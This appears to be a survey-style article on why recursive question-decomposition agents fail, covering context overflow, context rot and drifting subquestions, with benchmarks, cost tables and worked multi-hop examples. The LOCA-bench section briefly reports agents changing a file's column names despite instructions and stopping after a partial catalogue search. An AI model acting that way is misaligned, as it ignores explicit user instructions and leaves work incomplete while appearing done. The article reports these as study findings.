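# Failure modes of recursive subquestion trees in language-model agents

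## Question trees, hops and context windows

A recursive subquestion tree is a way for a language model to answer a question that is too hard to answer in one go. The model splits the question into smaller ones, keeps splitting any that are still too hard, and then combines the answers level by level until it has answered the original question. Programs that use this method are usually agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can use tools, such as a search engine, between steps. The method has some characteristic failures. The text it generates can become too long for the model to read at once, the subquestions can drift from the original question, a wrong answer low in the tree can make the answers above it wrong, and the process can stop without any answer.

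### A question with three hops

*Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) introduces its splitting method with a question that asks when "the battle of the birthplace of the performer of III" started. *III* is a 2006 album by the drummer Stanton Moore, whom the jazz magazine DownBeat describes as New Orleans-born, so the battle is the Battle of New Orleans, from the War of 1812. The battle is usually dated January 8, 1815, but a passage in a sample prompt from *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026) describes a series of engagements that ran from December 14, 1814 to January 18, 1815. Since the question asks for the start, December 14 is the better answer and January 8 is an easy mistake.

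Answering this question takes three hops. A hop is one fact that the agent must find before it can ask or answer the next step of a question. Here the agent must find the performer, then the performer's birthplace, then the date. Once it knows the city, it can name the battle without a separate search. A bridge entity is a person, place or thing that the agent finds at one hop and needs at the next. This question has two, Stanton Moore and New Orleans.

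Bridge entities make such questions hard to look up. *HyperProve* (Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the next useful fact may not resemble the original question at all. An article on the Battle of New Orleans would not normally mention an album from 2006, so a search engine that matches the question's wording will probably rank the article low or miss it entirely.

The hops in a question can branch as well as form a chain. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) represents each question as a graph, with a point for each hop and an arrow wherever one hop relies on the answer to another. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" is a three-hop chain with the answers Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling, in that order. Another three-hop question asks, in effect, when the first McDonald's opened in England, but it describes the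 restaurant as the thing McDonaldization is named after and England as the country that contains the village of Horndean. An agent can resolve those two descriptions in either order or at the same time, but it needs both answers before it can look up the opening date.

The graph belongs to the question. The question tree is what the agent builds in order to answer it, and one question allows several trees. Here is one for the running example, with the answers on the right:

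```
Root: the original question                            December 14, 1814
    What is the birthplace of the performer of III?    New Orleans
        Who is the performer of III?                   Stanton Moore
        What is Stanton Moore's birthplace?            New Orleans
    When did the Battle of New Orleans start?          December 14, 1814
```

Every line is a node, which is one question or subquestion. A leaf is a node that the agent does not split, and three of this tree's five nodes are leaves. Recursion depth is the number of levels below the root, so it is two here. An agent that split the root directly into the three leaf questions would build a tree of depth one for the same three hops, so a tree's depth is a poor guide to the number of hops in the question. Kim and colleagues always split a question into two. The MuSiQue questions come with decompositions that are flat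 lists of two to four subquestions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes these lists as using numbered placeholders for earlier answers.

### The recursive procedure

Most systems of this kind vary a short procedure:

```
solve(question, depth):
    answer = try_to_answer(question)
    if answer found: return answer
    if depth == max_depth or question cannot be split: return "no answer"
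    notes = []
    for sub in split(question):
        sub = fill_in(sub, notes)
        notes.append((sub, solve(sub, depth + 1)))
    return synthesise(question, notes)
```

On the running example, the first attempt at the root probably fails, because a search on the whole question returns passages that match "III" or "battle" but miss the chain between them. The procedure then splits the root and tries the birthplace question. If that fails too, it splits again, and the first leaf returns "Stanton Moore". The fill-in step now turns "the performer's birthplace" into "Stanton Moore's birthplace", which a search engine can handle. Once the birthplace question returns New Orleans, the same step fills that into the question about the battle. In the last line, synthesis, the agent combines the subanswers into an answer to the parent question. This takes little work in a pure chain like this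 one, because the last subanswer is already the answer. A question that compares two people's ages requires more synthesis.

The order in which the agent answers child questions matters because a subquestion that depends on a bridge entity is close to meaningless until the agent has found that entity. Kim and colleagues therefore finish the prerequisite branch before starting the one that depends on it.

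The depth limit guarantees that the procedure ends, provided each step does. If every split produces two children, a tree with maximum depth *d* has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*d* = 2^(*d*+1) − 1 nodes. Kim and colleagues set the limit at 4, which allows 31 nodes. With three children per split, the same limit would allow 121. Real trees are usually much smaller because many nodes succeed at the first attempt without splitting. Kim and colleagues measured an average of 5.7 model calls per question, and each node takes at least one call, so their trees averaged at most 5.7 nodes.

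### One transcript or separate contexts

The pseudocode does not specify what the model can see while it works on a node. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. The window serves as an agent's working memory, so the model cannot use anything that is outside it at that moment. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the window of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, as 272,000 tokens. Accuracy may fall as the text grows, even long before the window is full, an effect known as context rot.

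In a shared transcript, the work on every node goes into one context and stays there. By the time the agent looks for the date of the battle, that context holds the failed search on the original question, whatever the agent read about the album, and Moore's biography.

With separate contexts, each node starts fresh and returns only its answer. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Recursion of Thought*, show the mechanism on the sum 408 + 351. The first context contains that sum and two subproblems, 8 + 1 and 40 + 35. When the model reaches a subproblem, it writes a special marker instead of an answer. The marker opens a new context containing only the subproblem, and the result later replaces the marker. The problem 40 + 35 splits again, into 0 + 5 and 4 + 3, but only its result, 75, enters the first context, where the model then calculates the final answer, 759. Lee and Kim also wrote out the same steps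 as one continuous sequence. On their harder problems, that sequence exceeded the 2,048-token limit of their version of GPT-3, whereas the separate contexts fit.

Two later papers describe this in programming terms. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a call pauses the current context and starts a child. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the paused contexts as a stack of frames, with only the top one visible to the model. When a child finishes, its frame disappears and its answer is added to the end of the parent's text. While the agent is looking for the performer of *III*, the stack has three frames: the root, the birthplace question and the performer question.

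Giving each node its own context saves space, but the node then has only the wording of its subquestion to show what its parent needs. If the parent asks "When was the Battle of New Orleans?", the child cannot tell that the original question was about when the battle started, and January 8, 1815 would be a reasonable reply. Some systems fall between separate contexts and a single shared one. Kim and colleagues, for example, keep a running history to which each node adds its question, the passages it retrieved and any answer it found, and later nodes work from that history.

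### From human workspaces to recursive models

Ought, a non-profit research group, described a version of this procedure in a May 2018 talk, with people in place of models. Each participant receives a question in a workspace and can reply to it, write notes, or ask subquestions, which go to other participants. A budget limits how large the tree can grow. Participants see only their own question and the answers to their subquestions. Ought named the project factored cognition and explained the idea in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment about what would still be out of reach if you had 15 minutes for a question but could hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom could do the same in turn.

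Ought's purpose was to make delegation to AI safe. When developers train a system only on whether its results are good, they cannot easily tell what its reasoning is aimed at. Ought wanted to record human reasoning in steps so small and isolated that nothing could build up unseen in one participant's head, and then train a model to imitate those steps. Any bad outcome would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Ought said this was far from a guarantee of good behaviour, but a better starting point.

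The plan depends on whether hard thinking can be divided into such pieces, and Ought itself raised a difficult case. Someone who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook draws on concepts learned in the earlier chapters. It is not obvious how a crowd of people with 15 minutes each could replace that accumulated understanding.

Ought then tried it with people, in seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, about 50 hours of work in total. Most of the questions were SAT reading-comprehension questions, and participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought believed that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and judged the method "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly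 hard". The sessions were exploratory, meant to improve the set-up, and are better evidence about the overhead of splitting questions than about the limits of doing so.

EleutherAI, a research group, applied the idea to a language model by having GPT-3 evaluate arithmetic functions defined in terms of other functions. Each level of nesting multiplied the number of subproblems. With one level, splitting the problem and recombining the answers raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22.0%. With three levels, accuracy was 0.9% with splitting and 0.0% with direct answers. Splitting helped, but not enough to make up for the model's unreliability at the individual steps.

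Methods for ordinary questions followed in 2022. Kim and colleagues sort them by when they split the question. Self-Ask has the model write each follow-up question after seeing the previous answer, while least-to-most prompting plans the sequence in advance. *Decomposed Prompting* (2022) passes each subquestion to a component for retrieval or for answering. One of its examples, similar to the question about *III*, goes from an album to its performer, MC Eiht, and then to his birthplace. These methods produce sequences more often than deep trees.

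Agents that hand parts of a task to copies of themselves came next. Zhang and colleagues cite several from 2025. Their own recursive language models, published in December 2025, keep a long prompt outside the context window and write code that calls the model on pieces of it. At recursion depth zero, the model makes no sub-calls. At depth one, the root model can call plain language models, and at greater depths the models it calls can make recursive calls of their own.

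### Benchmarks and scores

Three tests that recur in this literature use multi-hop questions. HotpotQA consists of two-hop questions that crowd workers wrote. According to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), 80% of them depend on a bridge entity and 20% compare two things. 2WikiMultiHopQA is much larger, with 192,606 questions of four types. Some of these leave the bridge implicit. *ConRAG* (2026) explains that a question may ask for someone's paternal grandfather without mentioning the father, who must be identified first.

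Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because models could often skip hops in the older tests. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The accompanying text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. Trivedi and colleagues made MuSiQue's roughly 25,000 questions by combining single-hop questions from existing datasets, and filtered out combinations in which a trained model could answer a later step without the earlier answer. Every question has a known number of hops, from two to four, which makes MuSiQue the most useful of the three for measuring how performance changes with hop count. However, only 405 of the 2,417 answerable questions in the development set have four hops.

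Two other tests mainly measure how systems handle large amounts of text. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions whose answers require several documents from a fixed collection. Zhang and colleagues gave their systems 1,000 documents per question, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG requires totals and comparisons over a long list of entries that the model must first label, so nearly every line affects the answer. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, the list is about 131,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's context window.

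Most results for multi-hop questions are given as two scores, exact match (EM) and F1. EM is the share of answers identical to the reference answer or to one of its accepted variants. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "December 14, 1814", the answer "December 1814" scores 0 under EM but has *P* = 1 and *R* = 2/3, for an F1 of 0.8. The wrong date "December 18, 1814" still gets an F1 of 0.67.

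Some papers also have a language model judge whether each answer is correct, which is usually more lenient than EM. Nguyen Phu and colleagues report that their system scores 42.8 for EM, 59.2 for F1 and 71.6 for judged accuracy on MuSiQue. The 28.8-point gap between EM and judged accuracy is larger than most of the differences between competing methods, so scores from different papers are comparable only when the answers are marked the same way.

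## How a question tree fills the context window

As a question tree grows, it can cause overflow, where the text the agent needs exceeds the context window, or context rot, where the model's performance declines as its input gets longer. Context rot can start while the text still fits. A large enough window prevents overflow for a given tree but does not by itself reduce context rot. People often confuse the two problems because both get worse as a run gets longer.

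When the text exceeds the context window's fixed limit, the program running the agent can stop with an error, drop the oldest text, or replace old text with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Dropping the oldest text is risky in a question tree with a shared transcript because the original question comes first. *T1* (2026), a paper on training command-line agents, reports a training run in which mismatched length settings made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, and the program kept only a short fragment instead. Having lost most of their history, the agents repeated work they had already finished, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

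Context rot has no fixed starting point and produces no error message. How early it starts depends on the model, the task and what else is in the text. It is also hard to measure because longer tasks are usually harder, and either the length or the difficulty could cause a drop in accuracy.

### How fast the transcript grows

Suppose every split produces *b* subquestions, and the agent keeps splitting to depth *d* in every branch. The number of nodes is then

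1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1).

In a shared transcript, the final length is the number of nodes times the tokens each one adds. The table below uses an illustrative 4,000 tokens per node, enough for the subquestion, a few retrieved passages, some reasoning and an answer.

| Subquestions per split | Depth | Nodes | Final transcript (tokens) | Total tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
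| 2 | 2 | 7 | 28,000 | 112,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 60,000 | 480,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 31 | 124,000 | 1,984,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 63 | 252,000 | 8,064,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 52,000 | 364,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 160,000 | 3,280,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 121 | 484,000 | 29,524,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 364 | 1,456,000 | 265,720,000 |

Each extra level multiplies the transcript's length by roughly the branching factor *b*. GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens would only just hold the binary tree of depth 5, and would not hold the ternary tree of depth 4.

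The last column is larger because the model rereads the transcript at every node. A model keeps nothing between calls except the text it receives, so the program has to send the whole transcript each time. If each node takes one call and adds *t* tokens, the call at the *k*-th node covers *kt* tokens, and the total for *N* nodes is

*t* + 2*t* + … + *Nt* = *tN*(*N* + 1)/2.

If each node adds 4,000 tokens and the agent rereads the whole transcript at every node, a 31-node tree requires the agent to read 4,000 × 496, or about 2 million, tokens. That is 16 times the transcript's final length. The total grows with the square of the number of nodes, so doubling the nodes roughly quadruples the tokens read. Agents that search, read and answer in separate calls reread even more.

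The September 2026 announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a standard price of $10 per million input tokens. At that price, the 31-node tree would cost about $20 in input, compared with $1.24 to read the same text once. Caching lowers the bill because a provider can store and reuse its processing of the earlier text, but a long context still adds to the cost. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured how fast three open models generate text on rented hardware. Serving them with a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made each new token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

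How close real trees come to these figures depends mostly on what the agent reads. The trees that Kim and colleagues built averaged at most 5.7 nodes, which at 4,000 tokens each would be under 23,000 tokens, far from filling any current window. Research questions can involve longer documents. Those that Zhang and colleagues took from BrowseComp-Plus average 6,000 to 11,000 tokens, so a node that reads even one in full exceeds the 4,000-token allowance. At 10,000 tokens per node, the 31-node tree needs 310,000 tokens and no longer fits in GPT-5's window. Broader agent work can use even more tokens. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) reports an average of 90 tool calls and 1 million tokens per scenario for 32 scenarios based on daily AI use.

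The order of the work also matters, because an agent that finishes one branch before starting the next writes the root's synthesis last, when the transcript is longest. If the model's performance declines as the context grows, the decline will affect the step that produces the final answer.

### The same tree in separate contexts

With separate contexts, each window holds one node's work and its children's answers. If each answer takes 100 tokens, a window holds 4,200 tokens in a binary tree and 4,300 in a ternary one, whatever the depth. By the same count as before, the 31 nodes process about 127,000 tokens in total instead of 2 million. Formal work on recursion with limited context builds on the same saving.

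Belcak and colleagues define the peak length of a run as the size of its largest single context, and its total length as the sum of the final sizes of all its contexts. Overflow and rot depend on the peak. Separate contexts cut the peak sharply, but they do not necessarily cut the total, because in practice the parent has to pass on some background along with the subquestion. The figure of 127,000 leaves out that background.

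Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, measured both effects. They gave agents packages of instructions for parts of a task. An agent either loaded a package into its main context or handed it to a subagent, which worked in a fresh context and returned only its output. For stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents lowered the peak on more than 80% of tasks but used substantially more tokens overall, because the main agent had to repeat information from its own context to each subagent. For weaker models the peak fell less, and sometimes it rose. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think this is because weaker models working in one context often gave up early, which kept the peak low but left the task unfinished.

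Separate contexts can also overflow if the tree is wide enough. A parent with 50 children that each return a 2,000-token report would have to read 100,000 tokens before writing its own answer.

### Evidence that length alone lowers accuracy

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) did more than any other study to separate the effect of text length from that of task difficulty. Chroma, an AI retrieval company, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on simple tasks that stayed the same while the surrounding text grew. Most of the tests were versions of "needle in a haystack", in which the experimenter hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Chroma used eight text lengths and put the sentence in 11 positions.

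In the usual version of this test, the hidden sentence shares many words with the question, and models do very well. Chroma wrote eight hidden sentences per topic, with varying similarity to the question. The better models found even the least similar ones in short texts, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar sentences. Passages that answer later hops are often just as unlike the original question.

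Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences that nearly answer the question. When the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave advice from a college professor and another gave the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the drop in accuracy grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer. A shared transcript collects distractors because its branches deal with related people and places. In the question about the album *III*, passages about the final day of the Battle of New Orleans are distractors for a subquestion about when the battle started.

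Of Chroma's tests, the one that asked questions about old chat histories is closest to the choice between a shared transcript and separate contexts. Each of its 306 prompts had a full version of about 113,000 tokens and a short version of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. Every model did better on the short version. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not contain the dates it needed, although they were there. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of short contexts, because Chroma used labels and manual edits to select exactly the right 300 tokens, while an agent has to decide for itself what to pass on.

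Some of the results are harder to interpret. Unexpectedly, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left them in order. Models also made more mistakes when copying longer strings of a repeated word with one different word inserted, but in that test the output grows along with the input. Chroma does not explain any of these results.

### What happens when an agent's surroundings grow

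An agent gathers its own context as it works, so it can fail in ways that a single long prompt does not reveal. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has 15 tasks for agents in simulated versions of services such as email and Google Sheets. In one, the agent has to find all of a student's final exams, some announced on a course website and others by email, and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay fixed while the amount of material grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five versions at each length, 525 in all, and a script checks whether the result is correct.

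The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed, by the amount of material in tokens.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
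| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Overflow accounts for only part of this decline. When a run outgrew the window, the program kept only the most recent text. At 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, and the model repeatedly called tools to recover what it had lost. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 21.3% even though its runs at that setting averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its window.

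Even that drop is probably not all due to context rot. The instructions do not change, but a longer list of courses means more exams to find, and one wrong row fails the task. An agent that used its context perfectly would still have more chances to make a mistake. LOCA-bench is therefore better evidence about how agents behave in large environments than about the effect of length alone.

In the exam task, one agent ignored the emails and never looked up which course each exam belonged to. Another agent changed a file's column names despite instructions to keep them. A third had to search a shop's catalog for products that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. A fourth correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46.

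Stopping early was part of a wider pattern. For most models, tool calls and run length increased with the amount of material up to about 96,000 tokens and then levelled off, so the agents examined a shrinking share of the material as it grew further. In a question tree, such an agent would leave later branches unexplored or treat the first few answers as the complete set.

Zeng and colleagues also let the models write code that called the tools and returned only the final result, which kept the intermediate output out of the context. At 128,000 tokens of material, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%, and both models' runs were shorter. This suggests that the intermediate output had been lowering accuracy to some extent, although code is also more reliable than a model at going through a catalog page by page. Handing work to subagents was less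 successful. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.7% in an Anthropic framework that encourages their use. It sometimes launched many subagents without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself in an even longer context.

### Newer models

Models have become much better at finding things in long texts. In one OpenAI test, the model must reproduce the response to one of eight similar requests planted in a long conversation. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on those of 512,000 to 1 million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%.

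Results are more mixed when the model also has to reason about what it finds. In the GraphWalks test, the prompt describes a network of points and the model must list certain points in it. According to the website Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5's F1 score for searching outward from a starting point fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at 1 million, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at 1 million tokens when it only had to list the points that lead directly to a given one. Longer GraphWalks prompts describe larger networks, as Chroma points out, so the outward search gets harder as well as longer.

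*GraphNIAH* (2026) also tests reasoning about networks, and found no clear effect of length. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44% as the text grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The shortest text in this comparison was 200,000 tokens, so it could not show losses that occur at shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) found such losses in two recent open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, whose accuracy fell on two tests as the context grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Both models made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text. Chroma saw no such effect of position in its needle tests, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

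The measured effect of a long context can depend on what counts as a mistake. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports a small experiment in which gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, answered 100 arithmetic word problems, twice each, with between zero and about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in front. An instruction at the very top asked for the answer on a final line in a set format. The share of wrong numbers hardly changed, from 5.5% with no extra text to 6.0% with the most. But the share of responses without the required line rose from 0% to 25.5%, and in 47 of those 51 responses the number was right. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it no longer reliably followed an instruction from 63,000 tokens earlier. In a shared transcript, the original question and any instructions about the answer are also at the top, before all the text that accumulates later.

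### Long contexts or many steps

A bigger tree has more steps as well as more text, and the agent can make a mistake at every step. Two studies suggest that the number of steps can matter more than the length of the context.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on software tasks that required a series of repairs, each dependent on others. As task depth rose from 1 to 8, the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, and the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth happened by depth 4, but scores kept falling after that. Scores also fell with depth among runs with similar context lengths.

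In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine older models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, carry out sequences of 2 to 32 simple operations, such as keeping track of several account balances. The models saw either the full history or only a carried-over state and the most recent turns. Each doubling in steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and that cutting the context is likely to backfire.

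That conclusion is too broad for question trees. Sequences of at most 32 short operations probably never produced a context long enough for much context rot, so shortening it had little benefit, and the models lost information they needed. The result is evidence against simply discarding old text, but weaker evidence against giving a subquestion a fresh context that contains everything relevant to it. Both studies are a good reason not to assume context rot is the cause whenever a larger tree does worse than a smaller one.

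### Whether larger windows solve the problem

One could object that this problem is temporary. GPT-5 had a window of 272,000 tokens in 2025, and Artificial Analysis lists 1 million for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that, judging by the model's retrieval scores, OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing difficulties with long contexts.

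The objection is largely right for small trees. A question with two to four hops produces at most a few tens of thousands of tokens, unless the agent reads very long documents, and current models can hold many times that. The objection is weaker for larger trees because the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. At 4,000 tokens per node, expanding the context window from 272,000 to 1 million tokens makes room for only one more full level of splitting, whether each question splits into two subquestions or three. A binary tree with that extra level has 127 nodes. An agent that reread the shared transcript at each node would read 32.5 million tokens in total, which would cost about $325 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price without caching.

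Long contexts may also be unnecessary. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of multi-step tasks, including 824 multi-hop questions that each draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. They compared keeping the full history with summarising it whenever the total context reached a limit, and tried limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Across all these settings, summarising changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Short contexts did about as well and cost an estimated half as much or less to run.

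The same figures are also weak evidence of rot, since the full history did little harm. But most of the histories were not very long. On the two sets of software and command-line tasks for which Belcak and colleagues give figures, the median length was 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and the tasks.

Differences were larger when the task itself came with a long text. Belcak and colleagues let the agent look up parts of the text in files instead of reading it all at once. Depending on the test and settings, this changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by +1.0 to +30.9 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by −0.4 to +40.0. Some of the texts were longer than Claude Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, so its biggest gains may come more from avoiding overflow than from avoiding rot.

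OpenAI also still plans for full context windows. In Codex, its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this because repeated summaries can lose such details. *CompAct-Bench* (Pan, 2026) likewise finds that compaction still loses a lot of information, even with the strongest models.

According to Anchan and Sen, giving a subquestion its own context helps once an agent would lose more accuracy to a growing context than to handing over its work in a summary. They measured both losses for gpt-oss-20b on a bookkeeping task and predicted that fresh contexts would start to do better at about 10 steps. Their tests began at 20 steps, and fresh contexts did better at every length tested. In their account, fresh contexts don't help with ordinary multi-hop question answering, because its contexts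 stay so short that any loss in the handover outweighs the benefit.

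## How subquestions drift from the original question

Drift occurs when an agent splits a question into subquestions whose answers no longer combine to answer the original. It can happen even when the agent has plenty of room in its context window. Drift is hard to notice during a run because every search may return something useful and every node may get an answer, even though the answers address a different question.

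### A test for drift

The test for drift is whether correct answers to every subquestion, combined without mistakes, would answer the original question. If they would not, the fault lies in the subquestions, and better searching or reading cannot fix it.

The test applies to each subquestion together with any context the node receives. "Where was he born?" is a good subquestion in a shared transcript that has just named Stanton Moore, but in a fresh context it has no correct answer, so the tree fails the test.

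Two other failures can produce the same wrong answer as drift, even when the subquestions are right. The agent might ask when the Battle of New Orleans started and get back the wrong date, "January 8, 1815", which risks error propagation. Or it might find Moore's birthplace and later carry on as if it had never learned it.

*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives a real example of the difference between drift and forgetting. A MuSiQue question asks for the Greyhound bus station in the city where the performer of the album *Darlings* formed a band. The performer is Kevin Drew, the city is Toronto and the answer is the Toronto Coach Terminal. LogicRAG, which plans its subquestions in advance, drifted when it searched for the city where "the performer" formed a band before identifying the performer, and it retrieved passages about bands from other cities. IRCoT, which keeps everything it reads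 in one long prompt, had all three passages it needed and wrote that the band was based in Toronto, but it then followed a passage about Greyhound in Philadelphia and answered with the Philadelphia terminal. Clearer subquestions would not have prevented this second error, which was a case of forgetting.

Researchers use "drift" for several different things. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "context drift" to mean that an agent forgets its progress, then repeats tool calls or reopens explanations it has already ruled out. *NovelHopQA* (2025) applies "contextual drift" to a model that had to list four omens of a flood but included a crimson sunset from earlier in the story and left out the sputtering lanterns. Neither is drift under the test above, because the question never changed.

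### Three ways to lose the question

An agent can drop a constraint, as when it omits the word "start" from the question about the Battle of New Orleans. It can't detect the omission from the search results, because both versions bring up the same articles. Kang and Li found a larger omission in LogicRAG's plan for a question about who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The plan included a step to find the label of the theme's composer but no step to identify the guitarist, so the system named the owner of the wrong label.

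An agent can also leave a reference unresolved, as in "What is his birthplace?" when nothing says who "he" is. *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the needed evidence appeared in the top two search results for each subquestion, using 300 questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. The figure averaged 18.29% lower for the second subquestion than for the first. First subquestions usually named a specific person or thing, while second ones often said something like "this author". Second subquestions may also be harder for other reasons, so the missing names may not explain the whole gap.

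*Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) provides a more direct comparison by changing only how a question-answering system produces subquestions. The experiments used GPT-4o mini and 200 questions per dataset. The table gives F1 scores.

| How the system writes subquestions | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in advance | 39.4 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
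| All in advance, with missing names filled in later | 45.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, using the names already found | 49.9 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

The last method makes an exception for comparisons such as "Who is older, A or B?", which it splits all at once because the question already names both people. The gain on MuSiQue is large, but on HotpotQA, where questions have only two hops, the methods' scores are too close to distinguish reliably with 200 questions.

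Kang and Li call a subquestion self-contained if it identifies everything it asks about without relying on another subquestion's answer. In their example, the agent has already learned that the Rhine flows into the North Sea. A follow-up that asks where "the North Sea" meets the Atlantic is self-contained, but one that asks about "that sea" is not. A self-contained subquestion has no unresolved references, but it can still drift by asking for the wrong thing, as "When was the Battle of New Orleans?" does.

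Finally, an agent can ask a sensible question that has no bearing on the root. In the running example, "Which other albums has Stanton Moore made?" is clear and easy to answer, but its answer does not help the agent date a battle. *SAGE* (2026), which tests whether models can match an ambiguous phrase to the right picture, reports cases of what it calls decomposition drift. In one, the system correctly defined a facelift as surgery, then wrote three questions about physically lifting an object. A picture of a helicopter scored 0.99 out of 1 on those questions, and a picture of an operating room scored 0.001. In another, the system correctly identified Milk River as a river in Montana and Alberta, then asked about something "white or creamy", which favored a picture of a milk bottle.

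An irrelevant subquestion counts as drift only if it replaces one that the tree needs. If the agent also asks every necessary question, the extra one only uses more time and tokens. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared the number of subquestions its method wrote for 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with the number of facts each question required. The method wrote one too few for 12.4% of questions (F1 0.408), the right number for 46.4% (F1 0.479), and one too many for 39.2% (F1 0.686). The low score for missing subquestions is consistent with this definition of drift. The high score for extra ones does not show that adding a subquestion helps, because the method may have added them to easier kinds of question.

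### How small changes compound

Each of these mistakes can be small enough to pass as a rewording. In a deep tree, the rewordings add up if each node sees only the question its parent wrote. Here is one way it could happen in the running example:

| Level | Question | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | When did the battle of the birthplace of the performer of *III* start? | |
| 1 | When was the battle of Stanton Moore's home city? | "Start" is gone |
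| 2 | When was there a battle in New Orleans? | "The battle of" is now "a battle in" |

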